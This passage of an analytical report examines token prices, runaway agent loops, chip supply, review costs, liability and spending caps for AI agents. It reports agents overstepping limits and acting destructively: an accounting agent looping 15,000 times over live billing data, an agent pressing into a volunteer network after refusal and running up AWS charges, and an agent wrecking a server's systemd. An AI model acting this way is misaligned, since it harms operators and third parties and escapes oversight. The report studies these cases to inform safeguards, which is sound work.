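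Use after 14 August is harder to reconcile with a strong response to price. When OpenRouter's half-price offer on Terra and Luna ended, the price of both models doubled. At an elasticity of 1.1, use should have fallen by more than half. Instead, customers used 38% more tokens a day over the next six days than the daily average during the discount. Both models were only a few weeks old, so much of the growth may have come from developers who would have discovered them anyway. The discount may also have persuaded people to do the work of switching, and the higher price then gave them little reason to switch back. However, only about a third of the customers who had tried the models were still using them, so a small number of large accounts must have driven the increase.

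By November, the pattern on OpenRouter had changed again. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports from OpenRouter's latest data that spending on tokens had levelled off and that elasticity was falling "ever closer to zero". Both can be true only if the average price customers paid had also stopped falling. If prices were still falling steeply, spending would have fallen with them at an elasticity near zero. It would have stayed flat only if use grew about as fast as prices fell, which is an elasticity of about 1.

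An elasticity somewhat below 1 seems reasonable for a single year, and 1 is plausible for companies that spend a fixed budget. Even at 0.5, use roughly triples after a tenfold price fall. If a steady share of agents' actions are messages to maintainers and public offices, the work of handling those messages also triples, while the companies sending them spend less than before.

### People who never see the price

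These estimates describe customers who pay for their own tokens, which employees usually don't. Uber's leaderboards gave engineers a reason to use more tokens, and several other technology companies had leaderboards too, according to Ramp (2026). Under such a scheme, running a wasteful agent can improve an engineer's standing at work. Uber later displayed a running cost on every engineer's screen, but the company still paid it. Employees feel the effect of the price only through a manager, often weeks later when the bill arrives.

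Someone who uses a stolen access key has even less reason to economise, because the provider charges the key's owner. Price limits the thief only if the owner notices the bill and cancels the key. Buyers of resold access usually pay less than the provider's price, and the reseller may have obtained the access by fraud. The people most likely to misuse agents may therefore be the least affected by the price of running them.

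Owners of local models have already paid for the hardware, so another hour of running costs them only electricity. Suppose a computer draws 400 watts while it runs an open model, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour:

0.4 kW × 24 hours × $0.15 = $1.44 a day

That is 6 cents an hour, or about $43 for a month of continuous use. If the computer would have been on anyway, the extra cost is lower. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, the computer could write 4.3 million tokens a day, enough for about 170 of the 50-call runs at under a cent each. The real number of runs would be lower because reading the input also takes time. The cached run costs 11 cents on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is probably the more capable model.

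The local owner's costs limit how many tokens agents can produce much more than how long one agent can keep working. Running 100 such computers means buying all 100, and each can produce only so many tokens a day. But keeping a single agent on the same task for a month costs less than a restaurant meal for two. A fall in token prices doesn't help this owner, but better open models do, because the same $1.44 then pays for a more capable agent.

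### Do businesses leave agents running?

In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) concludes from business data that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. Agents running around the clock would use a seventh of their tokens, or 14.3%, on Sundays. Sunday's share of the week's tokens was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's 6.5% share of corporate card transactions.

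The title goes further than the data. Suppose a share *a* of all tokens comes from agents that never stop, and the people behind the rest do a fraction *s* of their week's use on Sundays. Then

Sunday's share = *a*/7 + (1 − *a*)*s*

If the share of employees' AI use that falls on Sundays is the same as for their company card use, agents that never stop account for about 0% of tokens. If only 3% of employees' AI use falls on Sundays, these agents could account for 29% of tokens. If employees use no AI on Sundays, the agents' share could be up to 44%.

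Many automated agents would also run mostly during office hours, even with no one supervising them. Medisetty writes that a growing share of Uber's sessions start automatically, for example to review new code or investigate a failed test. Those agents have little to do when the engineers aren't working. Low usage on Sunday also doesn't rule out an agent that gets stuck on Monday morning and retries until the evening.

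Falling prices haven't removed whatever keeps business agents from running all weekend. The average price per token fell by roughly half between the spring and autumn of 2026, but Sunday's share of weekly token use also fell. A lack of trust in unsupervised agents, or a shortage of tasks that can safely wait until Monday to be checked, would explain this better than the cost of tokens does. The total number of tokens used on Sundays would still have risen if weekly use grew by more than 56% over the period.

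## Does a growing bill stop an agent that is stuck in a loop?

A growing bill can only prompt a person to stop an agent, and that person often sees the bill after the money is spent. When each call costs less, a faulty agent makes more calls before the total is large enough for anyone to notice.

### Why an agent keeps retrying

An agent can get stuck in a loop without anyone attacking it. For example, a tool that reformats a record may return an error, and the model, still trying to finish its task, may keep calling it. The provider bills for each attempt, but the growing cost doesn't stop the loop unless a developer has set a limit. The model often can't weigh the cost itself because its input includes the task and the errors but not the running total.

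Retrying is sensible up to a point, since many failures are temporary. Suppose 90% are temporary, and each retry then has a 50% chance of working. In the other 10%, the tool will never work. Suppose also that success is worth $20. After nine failed retries, the chance that the failure is temporary has dropped from 90% to 1.7%, and another retry is worth about 17 cents on average. An agent that pays 25 cents a call should therefore give up after nine failed retries, and one that pays 1.25 cents should give up after 13. Because a twentyfold difference in price justifies only four more retries, an agent that makes thousands must be ignoring the cost rather than responding to cheap tokens.

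Some loops come from the software around the model. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines a "goal mode" in OpenAI's coding agent that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, even when the agent is only waiting for something to finish. The agent has to keep checking to prove that it is waiting, and only one of the available models has a tool for pausing. At each check, the model rereads a record of hundreds of thousands of tokens. At the cached price of GPT-6.2 Astra, rereading 200,000 tokens costs 8 cents, so waiting would cost about $29 an hour if the agent checked every ten seconds.

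In the developers' archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all input tokens. On average, each used about 72 times as many as an ordinary session. Some of those tokens must have gone to useful work, since people give this mode their longer tasks. Users on a subscription would not see a growing bill, and would instead find that a week's allowance had run out in a day.

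### The accounting agent

A global financial-services company assigned an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts and let it read and change internal billing databases. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes the case to a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant, Google's security firm. The agent encountered a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour. The loop ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

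Those figures work out to roughly $3.33 a call and at least four calls a second. Both are high for a single agent that waits for each answer before asking again. A model call usually takes several seconds, and $3.33 would buy over 800,000 input tokens on Claude Opus 5.5. The agent may have been running many attempts in parallel, or some of the calls may have gone to paid services other than a model. Churchill doesn't say how much of the money went to inference, who noticed the loop, or what stopped it.

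The bill didn't stop the agent in time. At $3.33 a call, it would have passed $100 after 30 calls, or about seven seconds. Even someone who got a message at that moment and read it immediately would have had little chance of stopping the agent within its first few hundred calls.

### The agent on a hobby network

The second case lasted longer, and the bill did have an effect. DN42 is a network run by volunteers who want to practise with the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an agent opened a request in the project's registry, saying its user wanted it to join the network and index it. The agent asked an administrator to register it because its instructions did not allow it to write code there. Lan Tian (2026) describes in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* how volunteers closed the request and told the agent to read the guide and ask its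 owner for permission.

The agent then submitted a registration and set up servers on Amazon Web Services (AWS), for which its operator had given it an access key. About a day after the first request, the operator shut the agent down. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software company Waxell, quotes the operator's explanation: "the cost too high and much charges on card". About an hour later, an email to the network's mailing list listed the AWS bill as $6,531.30. Kelly notes that the public cannot check the original messages, so the story depends on Lan Tian and on what the operator reported.

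This agent had a task with no obvious end, whereas the accounting agent was repeating a single failed step. According to a calculation in Lan Tian's account, scanning a block of 2¹²⁰ internet addresses at a billion addresses a second would take about 40 billion billion years. An agent can narrow the search, but someone still has to decide how much of an index is enough. Lan Tian also describes people who deliberately added to the trouble by trying to waste the agent's outgoing AWS traffic and to catch it in a "tarpit", a trap that feeds an AI endless text.

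The money apparently went to servers and traffic rather than inference, so cheaper tokens would have made little difference to the bill. An agent with a cloud account can spend heavily even if its inference is free.

The volunteers were discussing the agent on the morning it appeared, but they had no way to shut it down. The operator could shut it down, but did so only after the charges had accumulated. If spending was even over the day, it came to $272 an hour and passed $100 in about 22 minutes. The agent had told the volunteers that its AWS key would expire the following week. Another seven days at the same rate would have cost about $46,000.

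### How many calls fit under an alarm

Suppose a user asks for an alert once an agent has spent $100. The uncached 50-call run on Claude Opus 5.5 averages 25 cents a call, so the alert comes after 400 calls. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the average is 1.25 cents, so the alert comes after 8,000 calls. The table also includes cached prices and is based on an agent that makes a call every ten seconds.

| Model and caching | Average cost per call | Calls before $100 | Time taken |
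|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, uncached | 25 cents | 400 | 1.1 hours |
| Opus 5.5, cached | 3.2 cents | 3,100 | 8.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, uncached | 1.25 cents | 8,000 | 22 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, cached | 0.22 cents | 45,000 | 5.2 days |

A stuck agent is likely to get the cached price, because it sends nearly the same text again within seconds. If the record keeps growing, the table overstates how long a loop can go unnoticed. If each call added 2,000 tokens as before, an uncached loop on Opus would reach $100 after about 153 calls rather than 400. But many agents shorten their records, which limits the cost of each call and delays the alert again.

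The alert isn't the end of the delay either. If *A* is the amount that triggers it, *c* the cost of a call, *r* the number of calls per hour and *D* the hours between reaching that amount and somebody stopping the agent, the number of calls is

*N* = *A*/*c* + *rD*

The price per call affects only how many calls a looping agent makes before its bill reaches $100, not how many more it makes before the charges appear. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS logs a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. An agent that makes a call every ten seconds would make 8,640 more calls during that day. Its total would be 9,040 calls at 25 cents each and 16,640 at 1.25 cents, so a price twenty times lower would less than double the total. If someone stopped the agent an hour after it reached $100, the totals would be 760 and 8,360, an elevenfold difference. Slow billing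 is therefore the bigger problem when an agent runs fast or each call costs a lot, and a low price matters more once the billing data are prompt.

Automatic responses can have the same lag. AWS lets customers attach an action to a budget, such as withdrawing permissions, but it checks spending only when the budget figures refresh. InfoQ describes a $14,000 bill for Claude models and says a thief with a stolen key could run up the whole amount before such an action took effect. An alert based on the log of calls would come much sooner than one based on the cost of those calls.

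If the alarm counts spending by the month, as many budgets do, a sufficiently cheap loop never sets it off. An agent that makes a call every ten seconds makes 259,200 calls in 30 days, which total less than $100 if each costs under about 0.039 cents. That is 1/32 of the uncached cost of a call on Luna. If prices fell thirteenfold a year, calls would become that cheap in about 16 months. At the 4.7-fold rate for older abilities, it would take 27 months.

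The user could lower the alert threshold. At 1.25 cents a call, a $5 alert comes after 400 calls, just as the $100 alert did at 25 cents. This works for one agent with a predictable task, but it works badly for a company that watches only its total spending. If the company's agents normally cost $1,000 a day, give or take $100, the Luna loop adds $108 a day, which could easily be mistaken for a busy day's usage.

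A token count alone doesn't show whether a run is out of control. Rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (November 2026) describes a single prompt that kept an agent running for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived subagents used 2.34 billion of the tokens, or about two-thirds. At Opus 5.5's input prices, 3.57 billion tokens would cost about $710 if every one came from the cache and over $14,000 if none did. The larger bill would worry a small company by the next morning, while the smaller one might not get attention until the end of the month, even though the agents had done the same things.

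### When a cheap loop does little harm

In a lot of coding work, a loop that goes unnoticed because it costs so little also does little damage. An agent that calls Luna every ten seconds, at 1.25 cents a call, costs $4.50 an hour. If it is working on a copy of a program in a sealed test environment, with no network access and nothing to spend money on, the tokens are almost the whole loss, and the owner can delete the copy and start again. In that case, cheaper inference makes the failure less serious.

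A growing bill is not a good enough safeguard for the accounting agent. At 1.25 cents a call, its 15,000 calls would have cost under $190, but the agent would still have disrupted the company's transactions. The lower price would have removed most of the financial loss and much of the company's reason to investigate. The harm depended more on the agent's permission to change live records than on the price of a call, and such permissions are spreading. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes organisations deploying agents that can change the settings of live systems.

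The danger of a loop depends on the action it repeats. Reading a file a thousand times changes nothing, and writing the same correct value into a field a thousand times leaves it correct, but sending a payment a thousand times is disastrous. The risk is greatest when each pass adds something new, such as an order, a message or a different guess at how to repair a ledger.

An agent can do damage without repeating itself. *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a report lasertiger filed with OpenAI, describes an agent that wrecked the software that starts and manages a Linux server's services. The user put the cost at more than $10,000. Restarting a server takes very few tokens, so inference was probably a tiny part of that sum, and a spending alarm would not have helped at any token price.

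The owner's bill doesn't include the time other people spend dealing with the agent's messages. Suppose every fiftieth call in a loop sends a message that takes somebody 15 minutes to deal with. At 25 cents a call, the agent sends eight messages before it has spent $100, and the recipients lose two hours in total. At 1.25 cents a call, it sends 160, and they lose 40 hours. The owner gets the same $100 alert in both cases. Recipients may complain sooner, as DN42's volunteers did, but a complaint helps only if it reaches someone who can stop the agent.

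### Loops that never make the news

Publicised incidents are a poor guide to how often agents get stuck, because they are usually publicised for their large bills. Suppose a loop attracts attention only if it costs at least $5,000. A loop of 100,000 calls costs $25,000 at 25 cents a call but only $1,250 at 1.25 cents, so it would attract attention only at the higher price. As prices fall, reports of runaway bills could therefore become rarer even if agents get stuck more often.

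A case can become known for reasons other than a large bill. The DN42 agent bothered a group of people who write about networks for fun, and Lan Tian presented the story as one about that disturbance. Had the agent spent the same money scanning a company's private network, the operator might have paid and kept quiet, since businesses have good reasons not to publicize such mistakes. A loop on a local model produces no invoice and raises the electricity bill only slightly.

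People are more likely to find cheap loops when they study what agents do, regardless of the bill. Galileo Research (2026) summarises an experiment in which twenty AI researchers, some of them trying to cause trouble, interacted with a group of agents for two weeks. One failure they recorded was two agents getting stuck in a conversation with each other. The researchers were already watching, so they didn't need a large bill to notice it. Relux Works found its costly waiting loops in logs that most users would never read.

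## What still limits agents if tokens cost almost nothing?

Even when tokens are cheap, four things still limit agents: the supply of chips, the agents' own unreliability, the time people spend checking the work, and liability for harm. For a careful company, these keep the cost of a consequential action well above zero. Someone who skips the checks and can't be forced to pay for mistakes avoids most of these limits.

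### How many agents can the chips run?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the number of agents that all chips sold to date could run grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

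The two rates differ because moving data slows an agent down more than arithmetic does. To write each token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters and the record of the run so far from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models this for Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. While Kimi K2.6 writes, the chips spend longer moving data than calculating. A new chip with much faster memory and better links to its neighbours can therefore run many more agents, even if its arithmetic improves less. For that reason, Li (2026) compares chips on these features in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. In an extreme case reported by Forkast, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, ran 91,507 agents per megawatt of power, roughly 20 times as many as the company's older H200.

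These figures assume the model stays the same, but each year a smaller model can do a given task. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better models and software cut the cost of a fixed level of ability about threefold a year. If this gain multiplies with the 4.6-fold growth in hardware capacity, the world's chips can do about 14 times more work of a given difficulty each year, which is close to the rate at which the price falls. But the two gains may overlap, and Li expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

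The supply of tokens can still fall short of demand. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world could produce with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing about tenfold. Long agent runs can widen the gap because chips produce fewer tokens when the model has to read more text for each request. Epoch AI put the maximum output of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the amount of text.

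A provider that runs short of chips can ration them instead of raising prices. Anthropic, for example, reduced its usage quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. A provider can also put more users on the same chips until the chips reach their maximum output. In Epoch AI's simplified model, a rack of 72 chips reaches that limit at about 870 users if each request contains 8,000 tokens, and at 130 users if each contains 25,000. Beyond that, every extra user only slows down the others, so an agent may have to wait a long time even if each call costs a fraction of a cent.

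The total supply of compute is still very large. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) bases its estimates on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. It estimates that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient model. On the most capable models, the same hardware could match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

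Chip supply therefore mainly limits the heaviest users of the best models. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. A year at that pace would mean 4,096-fold growth, which no forecast level of chip production could support. But someone who uses a small model to send 10,000 forms needs only a tiny share of the supply, and a shortage would only delay the work.

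### Why long runs fail

An agent that makes a small mistake in the first hour may spend the next three building on it. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate, much as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in any given minute. If an agent completes half of all tasks that are *h* hours long, its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then

P = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

For an agent with a one-hour horizon, a four-hour task is like winning four coin tosses in a row.

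| Length of task | Chance of success | Average attempts per success | Hours of work per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 25% | 4 | 8 |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16 | 64 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 256 | 2,048 |

(The last column assumes that every failed attempt runs to the end.)

Cheaper tokens do little to lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. After a thirteenfold price fall, a user who could afford 64 hours of an agent's work can afford 832, but the longest task they can expect to complete grows only from four hours to just under seven. Making the agent more reliable helps much more. If its horizon doubled from one hour to two, it would complete the four-hour task a quarter of the time, and the expected work would fall from 64 hours to 16.

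The table is probably too pessimistic. Gus Hamilton reanalysed the METR data behind Ord's proposal and found signs that the failure rate falls as a run goes on, and Ord has accepted that this is probably right. If the rate falls as fast as Hamilton's range suggests, the agent completes the four-hour task about 16% of the time, so it needs about six attempts on average. Breaking up the task can also help. If a test checks the work after every hour and the agent repeats only the hour that failed, each of the four parts takes two attempts on average, and the whole task takes eight hours. This works only if each test reliably catches mistakes.

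Agents' horizons have also grown well beyond an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the newest models have nearly exhausted METR's set of tasks, which makes it hard to tell strong models apart.

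METR (2026) gives further reasons for caution. METR had only about 230 tasks in March, none longer than 30 hours. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, but they raise the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, in some cases doubling it. Agents may therefore be more reliable on shorter tasks than the usual figures imply.

Equal multiples of task length do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take a human rises from two to 30 minutes, but get steadily more difficult after that. The tenfold increase from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

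Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model. If horizons have kept doubling every three to seven months, a range that covers the recent and long-run trends, the longest would have reached between 30 and 120 hours by December 2026. METR's March tasks could not measure horizons that long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported rapid gains and growing difficulty in measuring them.

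A 50% chance of success is still far too low for many jobs. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. This limits a company that needs one long piece of work done properly, though less so each year, but it hardly limits someone who needs only a few of 10,000 attempts to succeed. When attempts are nearly free, unreliability can even lead agents to do more. An agent with a 6% chance of success makes 16 attempts where a perfect agent would make one, and other people may have to deal with the 15 failures.

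### The cost of checking

For complex tasks, human review of an agent's work can easily cost more than inference. For example, a task that would take a software engineer eight hours at $120 an hour would cost $960 in labor. If inference costs 3% of that and an engineer needs a fifth of the original time for review, each attempt costs $29 in inference and $192 in review. If half of all attempts succeed, each completed task takes two attempts on average and costs $58 in inference and $384 in review.

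A thirteenfold fall in the token price would reduce that $442 total by only $53, or 12%. Even if a failed attempt used five times as much inference as a successful one, inference would be less than a third of the total.

The cost of review also sets a minimum success rate below which an agent doesn't save money. Even with free inference, checking each attempt in this example would cost a fifth of what a person would charge to do the task. An agent that succeeded less than one time in five would therefore cost more than having a person do the work.

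Checking becomes harder when a task passes through several agents. *The Headless Firm* argues that standard ways of connecting agents can make them cheap to combine, which leaves verification as the decisive cost. The economy of small, specialised agents it predicts works only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of agents involved. If the cost grows with the square root of that number, going from two agents to 16 makes checking 2.8 times as expensive. But if a reviewer has to check how every agent's output fits with every other's, the number of pairs to check rises from one to 120. The paper relies on reusable tests to prevent this. Such tests seem realistic for software but much less so for legal disputes, where each case raises different questions.

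Better models haven't yet made review unnecessary. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for employees. There could also be too much work for people to review. If the most capable agents matched the hours of 140 million to 700 million employees, as Li and Bye estimate, and people spent one hour reviewing every five hours' worth of work, review would take 28 million to 140 million full-time workers. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Much of the computing power would have to sit idle or go to work that people don't review.

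Some work barely needs a reviewer because success is obvious. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which an open model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, without human input, for about $1,000 each. An attacker can check whether an attack reads the victim's files, so they needn't pay an expert to judge the result. Inference is then most of the cost, and a thirteenfold fall in its price would reduce the $1,000 to about $77.

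Other operators skip review because they have little to lose from bad work. The sender of the dubious security report described earlier expected to gain 10 cents from it. Paying an engineer to check it for an hour first would cost 1,200 times as much. Anyone who paid for that check would never send the report, so most of the reports that arrive are unchecked.

Human checking thus limits careful operators much more than careless ones. This limit is weakening even for careful operators as automated tests improve, and it will weaken further if they respond to a large increase in output by reviewing a smaller share of it.

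### When mistakes cost the operator nothing

The expected cost of errors, which *The Headless Firm* treats as a floor under the cost of acting, restrains only operators who have to pay for the harm. With that condition included, the cost of an action to the operator is

cost = *c* + *q* · *p* · *L*

where *c* is the cost of inference, *p* the chance of an error, *L* the loss it causes, and *q* the chance that the operator has to pay for that loss.

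A hypothetical agent that settles invoices makes one serious error in every 1,000 payments. Each error costs someone $5,000, and inference costs 1.25 cents a payment.

| Chance that the operator pays for an error | Cost per payment now | After a thirteenfold fall in token prices |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.01 | $5.00 |
| 1% | 6.25 cents | 5.1 cents |
| 0% | 1.25 cents | 0.1 cents |

In the first row, the price of tokens is almost irrelevant. A bank is in this position, since customers and regulators can easily find it and it has the money to pay. In the last row, the price of tokens is the whole cost, which is nearly true for someone who runs agents anonymously or with a stolen access key.

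Identifying the operator isn't enough if the operator can't pay. A person with only $500 to lose can ignore the other $4,500 of the damage, so their expected loss per payment is 50 cents instead of $5. *The Headless Firm* predicts that work in fast-changing fields will move from large companies to many small providers. These providers would often have little money to lose, so the liability floor could be lower in that economy than it is today. But the paper also expects large firms to regain ground if liability becomes concentrated. Customers who want someone to sue may well prefer a large supplier.

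An agent's operator also avoids paying for losses that are too small for anyone to pursue. In the DN42 case, Amazon could collect thousands of dollars because the agent's operator had given it a payment card. The volunteers who dealt with the agent had no comparable way to charge for their time.

The floor also falls as agents improve. If the invoice agent made one error in 10,000 payments, the expected loss per payment would drop from $5 to 50 cents, even for a bank. But if the bank then automated ten times as many payments, its total expected loss would be the same as before.

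Deliberate harm fits the formula less well, because a false claim for benefits does damage when the agent works as intended. The penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught restrains the sender. Cheaper inference changes neither, but it lets the sender make many more claims for the same money.

### Whose cost approaches zero?

Some agent work can become nearly free for everyone. For example, an agent searching for a mathematical proof can check each attempt with a computer program, and a failed attempt harms nobody. Only the supply of chips and the agent's ability to find the answer still limit this kind of work.

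For actions that affect other people, the cost approaches zero only for operators who skip checks and escape liability. Suppose a company's agent files forms at 1.25 cents each in inference. An employee who earns $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each form, which adds $1, and the company expects to pay another 50 cents per form for mistakes. It can file 66 forms for $100, and a thirteenfold fall in token prices wouldn't let it file even one more. An operator who never checks forms or pays for mistakes can already file 8,000 for $100, and could file 104,000 after the price fall.

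## What limits can users and model providers set instead?

Users can cap the number of steps an agent takes in a run, or the time or money it spends, and providers can cap how much an account uses per minute or per month. Many of these limits are off by default. Limits set in dollars allow more computing as prices fall.

### Caps on a single run

The simplest limit is a maximum number of steps. The software around the model counts each pass through the agent's loop and ends the run at the maximum. The agent in the earlier example repaired failing tests in four passes, and Anthropic points out that a cap of two would have stopped it before it changed anything.

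Default limits vary widely. Anthropic's toolkit has none, while OpenAI's stops a run after 10 passes unless the user removes the limit, according to OpenAI's release notes. LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, allows 25 steps, and Google's *Runtime Configuration* gives a default of 500 model calls. The 50-call run in the earlier example would finish under Google's default but stop a fifth of the way through under OpenAI's.

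A step cap works well against an ordinary loop. The accounting agent made 15,000 calls in an hour, and if it made them one after another, a cap of 200 would have ended the run in under a minute. But the cap doesn't limit what each step does, and a single step can run a script that sends 10,000 emails.

Developers can also limit the money, tokens or working time that a run uses. Docker's *Budget* describes all three limits for the company's agent software, with an example of 50 cents, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes. No limit applies by default. The time limit covers the agents' total working time, so time spent waiting for the user doesn't count.

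All the agents in a run share one Docker budget. If each had its own 50-cent budget, a run could spend $5 by starting ten of them. Anthropic's dollar cap also includes subagents, and its software blocks new ones once the cap is reached. LiteLLM, which passes requests from agents to model providers, can cap the calls or dollars in a session. According to LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, this works only if every call includes the session's identifier.

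Runs can overshoot these caps because the software usually checks them between steps. Anthropic's toolkit can calculate the cost of a response only after it arrives. In *When the docs fall short*, LinuxJedi set a cap of one cent and asked for a 2,000-word essay on bees, which cost about eight cents. An overrun of a few cents hardly matters, but Docker's time cap also won't interrupt a tool that is already running, and that tool could be halfway through sending emails to a mailing list.

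### Alerts and hard limits

A spend alert notifies someone when spending reaches a set amount, while a hard limit makes further requests fail. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, requests continue past the monthly amount a customer enters unless the customer also turns on a separate setting, "Enforce a hard limit". OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists hard limits for a whole organisation, a project or a single access key, so a developer can give each agent its own key and limit.

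Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* makes the same distinction between "Alerts only" and "Spend cap enforcement". Each cap covers one service in one project. It blocks new requests but doesn't shut down storage or machines that are already running, so these continue to add to the bill. A cap on model use would have missed most of the DN42 agent's spending, which apparently went on servers and traffic.

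Even within OpenAI, "budget" has meant both a hard limit and a soft threshold. In May 2024, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI project limit that rejected requests once spending passed it. A later forum post, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, describes the monthly budget as a soft threshold that didn't block requests. OpenAI now offers hard limits again. A customer who set a budget in 2024 and never reread the documentation could have lost the protection without noticing.

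Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had a budget of A$10 (about $7) on a Google Cloud account but was billed A$25,672.86 (about $18,400). Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* attributes the charges to an attacker, not a faulty agent. The attacker found a web service that Davies had published months earlier and sent more than 60,000 requests through it, all charged to Davies' account. The budget only triggered an alert, which arrived the next morning, after Google had already charged A$10,000. Another A$15,000 went through while Davies was talking to customer support.

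Google's own cap on the account was $2,000, but Google automatically moves customers to a higher tier as they spend more. The attacker's spending triggered an upgrade at $1,000, which raised the cap to at least $20,000. Google apparently waived the bill eventually.

A hard limit would have prevented most of Davies' charges. Google's project caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and customers must pay for any overspending in that time, according to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026). If Davies' bill built up evenly over ten hours, ten minutes would have added about $307. With a $7 hard limit, Davies would then have owed about $314, which is 45 times the limit but less than 2% of the actual bill.

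Providers' own monthly caps apply even when the customer sets nothing. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Google's billing page give these figures for paying customers:

| Provider | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest standard tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $500 | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Anthropic | $500 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Google (Gemini) | $250 | $2,000 | $20,000 to over $100,000 |

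An OpenAI customer reaches the highest of these tiers automatically after buying $500 of credit in total. The default cap at that tier is far too high to protect a small business from a runaway agent. Prepaid credit is a better safeguard, provided the business leaves automatic top-ups off.

### Stopping a run while it is live

The size of a monthly hard limit is a bigger problem than its speed. A $500 limit for a whole team would let one stuck agent make 40,000 uncached calls on GPT-5.6 Luna, which would take 4.6 days at one call every ten seconds. Every other agent on the account would then stop too. Microsoft's engineers argue that a monthly cap acts too late because the run that overspent has finished before anyone adds up the month. That is true of an alert or a slow bill, but a hard limit can take effect within minutes.

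Microsoft's TokenOps sets a budget for each run instead. It works in five steps:

1. Each run gets an identifier, which goes with it to any subagents and other programs it uses.
2. A shared ledger adds the cost of every call to that run's total.
3. Before each new call, a thin layer of code compares the total with the run's limits.
4. If the run is close to a limit, the code changes the next call, for example by choosing a cheaper model or shortening the text.
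5. If the run still reaches its budget, the code refuses all further calls until a person restarts it.

The engineers used fixed rules for these decisions, with no AI model involved, because they didn't want an agent to decide whether to stop itself.

In a demonstration of TokenOps, a research agent received garbled search results with the prices hidden, so it could never finish its task. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switched the agent to a cheaper model and instructed it to answer with the information it had. TokenOps then lowered the maximum response length and finally stopped the run.

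An early version passed every test despite a bug in how it tracked spending. Two agents shared a $2 budget, but each ran in a separate program that kept its own count, so together they could spend $4. The shared ledger fixed this. By default, though, each program still checks a local copy of the total and updates the ledger after the call, so agents that work at the same time may overspend slightly. A stricter setting checks the ledger before every call, which adds a short delay.

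In 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished within budget from 18 to 26. Microsoft ran the trials itself. It compared TokenOps only with having no controls, so the results don't show how much TokenOps improves on a simple step cap. TokenOps also can't tell whether an answer is right, so an agent that has to answer from garbled search results may cost less to run but still be wrong.

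Some of the system's ten rules would still work if tokens were free. One applies when an agent keeps repeating the same action with the same result, and another limits how many calls can run at once.

### Limits per minute and per week

Providers' rate limits are far too high to stop one stuck agent. The lowest standard limits that Anthropic lists for Claude Opus 5.5 are 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute, though new accounts may start lower. An agent that calls the model every ten seconds makes six requests a minute, and even the accounting agent averaged only about 250. The token limit also excludes cached input, which is most of what a looping agent sends.

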